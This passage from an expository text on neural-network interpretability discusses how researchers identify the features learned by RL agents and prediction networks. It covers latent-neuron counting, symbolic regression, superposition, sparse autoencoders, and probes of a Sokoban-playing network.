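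*A Resource-Rational Account of Human Eye Movements During Immersive Visual Search* looks for a policy that finds an object well while keeping the cost of searching low. The researchers could not calculate this policy directly, so they trained ten agents independently and used the result in its place. All ten reached high returns after about a million episodes and learned the same kind of stopping rule, ending the search once the agent's strongest belief about the object exceeded a threshold.

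This rule suggests looking for a feature that represents the strength of the leading belief. Ten agents agree on the rule, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but their agreement does not prove that it is optimal. All ten used the same learning algorithm and description of the scene, so they could share a mistake.

A hand-written program can also serve as a reference. *The Animal-AI Environment* describes a foraging task in which a simple program measures distances along 45 lines of sight and heads for the food. The researchers presented the program as an example of near-optimal play, and two trained agents scored about as well. These results set a minimum for the best possible score but provide little information about the trained agents' features. Because the program received distances and the trained agents received 64 × 64 pixel images, their similar scores are no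 reason to expect similar representations.

Another option is to assume that the agent is already optimal by its own standards and infer those standards. HealthExec's *Sophisticated neural network simulates rational thought processes* reports on one such study by Xaq Pitkow and colleagues. They trained a network to forage, recovered its internal model of the task and its preferences, and found computations in the network that were consistent with them. This approach needs no external optimum, but different standards can lead to the same behaviour. An agent that never visits a distant food source may expect to find nothing there, or it may have a strong preference against walking. Observing it in situations where these explanations predict different choices would help to distinguish them.

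### Foraging agents and incomplete lists

When nobody knows all the relevant features, researchers can still test whether a proposed list is complete. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained agents to find food and avoid poison in ViZDoom, a simulator based on the computer game Doom. Each agent had a satiety level between 0 and 100 that fell steadily and rose when the agent ate. The reward on each frame was the current satiety, and the agent died when satiety reached zero.

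Each network estimated the value of its current situation. The researchers used 100,000 frames to try to predict this estimate from the agent's satiety and the time until it next ate. They also measured how much the estimate fluctuated from frame to frame and used this to set an upper limit on how much these two features could explain.

Some networks received satiety as an input and others did not. For a network with neither this input nor a memory, satiety did not predict the value estimate, because the network had no information about it. For recurrent networks without the input, satiety did predict the estimate, because they could track it using memory. An investigator could have derived both results from the information available to each network.

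The two features together explained about three quarters of the variance for networks with the satiety input but no memory, and only a moderate share for recurrent networks. Sokoloski and colleagues conclude that recurrence lets an agent capture more about its environment than the immediate presence of food. If the unexplained variance is well above the noise and the regression has not missed a nonlinear relationship, the list of features is incomplete, although the unexplained variance alone is not enough to identify what is missing.

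Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for candidate features in their agents' behaviour. In their environment, ForageWorld, an agent has to find food and water, avoid predators and sleep. It lives on a grid of 96 × 96 squares but sees only 9 × 11 at a time, and food runs out where it has eaten. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of which food patch to revisit. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently, patches where they had seen more prey, and patches where they had eaten less often. They avoided patches where they had met more predators, and nearby water made no difference to their choices.

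Such a model gives a reasonable list of features to look for in the network, because the agent's choices vary with those features. The list is not complete, since the model can only weigh the features researchers put into it.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues then trained linear decoders on the 512-unit recurrent layer to predict how far the agent would be from its current position, and in what direction, after a given number of steps. For predictions up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, the decoders did better than a baseline built from the average distance travelled. The researchers interpret this as a sign of planning.

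A simpler explanation to exclude first is that the network's activations encode only the agent's current position. An agent near the eastern edge of the grid can move far only by going west or along the edge, so its current position gives some information about its future position. A stricter baseline would predict the movement from the current position alone. If the activations predicted it no better than this baseline, they would be evidence that the network represents the agent's position, but not that it plans.

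The network was also trained to output its position relative to where it had started. Without this objective, the decoders did no better than chance. The information about position therefore came from the extra objective, as it could have come from the autoencoder in the sub-grid world. The agents also did worse in large arenas without the objective, so the information was probably useful, even though training on rewards alone did not produce it.

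In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) point out that many strategies can earn a good enough reward in complex tasks, and that behaviour alone hardly distinguishes an agent that plans from one that follows a simple rule. The same score may therefore be compatible with several lists of features, so an investigator should write down a list for each plausible strategy.

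### Working without a list of features

When an investigator has no hypothesis about a system, Iten and colleagues suggest counting how many latent neurons the network needs, changing its inputs and watching the latent neurons, or changing the latent neurons and watching the output.

To count the neurons needed, the investigator trains networks with increasing numbers of latent neurons and finds the number at which the prediction error stops falling. SciNet's error stopped falling at two neurons for one qubit and six for two qubits, which are the correct numbers for pure states. Pure states are the most completely specified quantum states, and describing one takes 2(2ⁿ − 1) numbers for n qubits. The experiment by Poulsen Nautrup et al. found 15 for two qubits because it included mixed states, which are less completely specified. The investigator can therefore learn something about the system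 from the count before anyone has named its parameters. If the error stays high however many neurons there are, the observations probably lack some of the necessary information, as happened with SciNet when the researchers left out some of the required measurements.

The number of neurons does not identify which features the network has learned. In the sub-grid world, the three coordinates take three neurons, and so do the three distances to the goals.

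Changing the inputs works well when they are already features. Raising x by one in the sub-grid world should change one latent neuron and leave the others unchanged. In the charged-particle experiment, changing only one of the recorded positions makes the particle jump off its path and back, which no mass or charge could cause. A latent neuron's response to this impossible path would reveal little about what the neuron stores. To produce possible paths, the investigator would have to vary the mass or the charge, and so would need to know that they matter.

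Changing a latent neuron's value shows its role in the task. Suppose an investigator who knows nothing about coordinates varies neuron 1 in the sub-grid network across its range. As with the swaps described earlier, only decoders 1 and 3 should respond, and for both, the useful move should switch to its opposite halfway through the range. The investigator could reasonably guess that the neuron stores a position along an axis with a goal in the middle, and could then test that guess on new positions.

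Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data. Iten and colleagues propose it for later work, either to describe what the encoder and decoder compute or to connect the latent neurons to a hypothesised representation. In the charged-particle experiment, it could find that the third neuron follows q₁q₂ without anyone suggesting a product. The investigator would still have to supply m₁, m₂, q₁ and q₂ as variables, and no formula would fit if the charges were left out.

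The search can also find formulas that fit by chance. With four variables and the four basic operations, there are 64 ways to write a formula with one operation, 2,048 with two, and about 176 million with five. Many of these are equivalent, but enough distinct formulas remain to fit a small sample by chance. The investigator should prefer short formulas and test them on data the search did not use.

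Poulsen Nautrup et al. suggest sorting the data by how the latent neurons respond. In the sub-grid world, sorting positions by the value of neuron 1 should give twelve groups of 144, and the investigator would soon notice that the positions in each group share an x value. This method can also reveal features that nobody had listed. If neuron 1 stored |x − 6| instead, sorting would give seven groups, and positions with x = 3 and x = 9 would be in the same one.

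The investigator still has to recognise what the members of a group have in common, which is easy when each position comes with three coordinates. Photographs or long texts in a group share countless properties, and people tend to notice the ones they already have words for. Sorting by single neurons also gives unhelpful groups when each feature is spread over several neurons. For example, a neuron that stores 0.8x + 0.6y groups (3, 8) with (6, 4) because both give 7.2, although the two points differ in both coordinates.

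Game-playing networks are an attractive place to look for unfamiliar concepts because they can play better than people. Taufeeque and colleagues mention such research on AlphaZero, a game-playing system, among work that found evidence of looking ahead or of high-level concepts important for the game.

| Method | What it provides without a list of features | What the investigator must still supply |
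|---|---|---|
| Counting latent neurons | How many numbers the task needs | What the numbers mean |
| Changing inputs | Which inputs a neuron depends on | Realistic changes to the inputs |
| Changing latent neurons | Which outputs a neuron affects, and how | A description of the pattern |
| Symbolic regression | A formula | The variables in the formula |
| Sorting by response | Groups of similar inputs | What the members of a group share |

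These methods still require a hypothesis, but the investigator forms it later. This delay is harmless if the investigator tests the description on inputs or networks that were not used to find it. The test should at least use new inputs, but it is better to train a second network from a different starting point and check whether the same description fits. If it does, the description is more likely to reflect the task than the peculiarities of one network.

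### More features than neurons

In all the examples so far, each feature has at least one neuron or direction of its own. A network can also store more features than it has neurons if only a few features are active at a time, which is called superposition.

Suppose two neurons must store three features, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1. When active, A adds (1, 0) to the neurons' values, B adds (−0.5, 0.87), and C adds (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120° apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the neurons' values by that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces negative totals with zero.

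| Active features | Values of the two neurons | Readings for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

Superposition is useful mainly for features that are rarely active, because the readings are correct when at most one feature is active and wrong otherwise. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, errors occur in 0.7 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent if each is active half the time.

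The comparisons described earlier also fail here. Each neuron responds to at least two of the features, so no neuron matches a single one. A linear regression from both neurons predicts each feature with an R² of only two thirds, because the R² values of linear predictions of independent features cannot add up to more than the number of neurons. If 512 neurons stored 10,000 independent features, the average R² could be at most about 0.05, even if the network could recover every feature correctly whenever it mattered. A low R² from a linear regression is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing from a network of this kind.

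A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It receives the activations h of the first network and passes them through a hidden layer with more units than h has values. From these units it reconstructs h. If a is the list of its hidden values, which cannot be negative, and ĥ is the reconstruction, it minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes each active unit, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with few of them. Each unit contributes to the reconstruction along a direction of length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making all the aᵢ tiny and the directions very long.

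In the example with three features, a sparse autoencoder with three units could learn one unit for each feature. The penalty would slightly distort their values. When only A is active, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, where a is the value of the unit for A. This loss is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.1, a would be 0.95 instead of 1.

With a fourth unit, the autoencoder may learn a feature that does not exist. When A and B are active together, describing them with two units adds about 2λ to the loss. But their sum (0.5, 0.87) has length 1, so a single unit for this direction adds only about λ. If A and B often occur together, the autoencoder can reduce its loss by using one unit for the pair. An investigator who treated the units as a list of features would count four, although the network stores three. The list depends on the number of units and on λ as well as on the network.

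The units of a sparse autoencoder also come without labels. The investigator usually looks at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and describes what they have in common, as when sorting inputs by response. This description is a hypothesis and needs the same tests as any other, including an intervention to check that the network uses the feature.

Its assumption also does not suit every system. The coordinates in the sub-grid world always have a value, so they are never inactive the way that A, B and C are. A sparse autoencoder might divide the x-axis into ranges and give each range its own unit. An investigator who expected a single quantity from the optimal policy would then find several units.

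### Networks with known contents

An investigator can find out how far to trust these methods by trying them on a network whose contents are already known. The simplest way is to write the weights by hand:

1. Choose the features and how often each is active.
2. Choose the weights that mix them into a smaller number of neurons.
3. Give the activations, but not the features, to someone who applies the method.
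4. Compare the features that this person reports with the true ones.

Joshi and colleagues similarly tested scores on artificial encoders. For a sparse autoencoder, the investigator could repeat the test with rare and common features, pairs of features that often occur together, and different values of λ. A method that fails these tests is unlikely to work on a trained network, but success is less informative because networks written by hand tend to be tidier than trained ones.

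An investigator can also use the rules of a game to list expected features, without knowing how to play it well. A network that must predict every legal next move from the moves so far has to distinguish any two positions with different legal moves, so it can be expected to represent the contents of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues note that linear probes have found the game state in several networks trained on game sequences.

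Researchers can also examine a trained network's weights to work out what it has learned. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly did this for a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. They found that particular channels of the hidden state store future moves. Each channel has its own direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. The weights between these channels extend a plan square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and obstacles receive negative values.

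This agrees with what Bush and colleagues inferred from their probes, that the network's method resembles a search from both ends at once. The agreement is useful because the weights, unlike a probe, are part of the network's computation. It is less clear whether to call the method a search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value, and they found no sign that their network calculates such values. They had low confidence in this conclusion because the network might compare plans in a way their probes could not detect.

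A known scientific theory can be the wrong reference for a network that makes accurate predictions. SciNet's weekly rule for Mars and the Sun, for example, contains no masses and no forces, and the task did not require them, because every example came from the same solar system. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius r around a star of mass M, Newton's theory gives the angular speed

ω = √(GM/r³),

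where G is the gravitational constant. If M and r never change, ω is just a fixed number, and a network can learn it without representing either quantity. To test for Newtonian mechanics, an investigator would have to vary the star's mass and the radius and ask for predictions that depend on both. Doubling M at the same radius, for example, should raise the predicted speed by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent.
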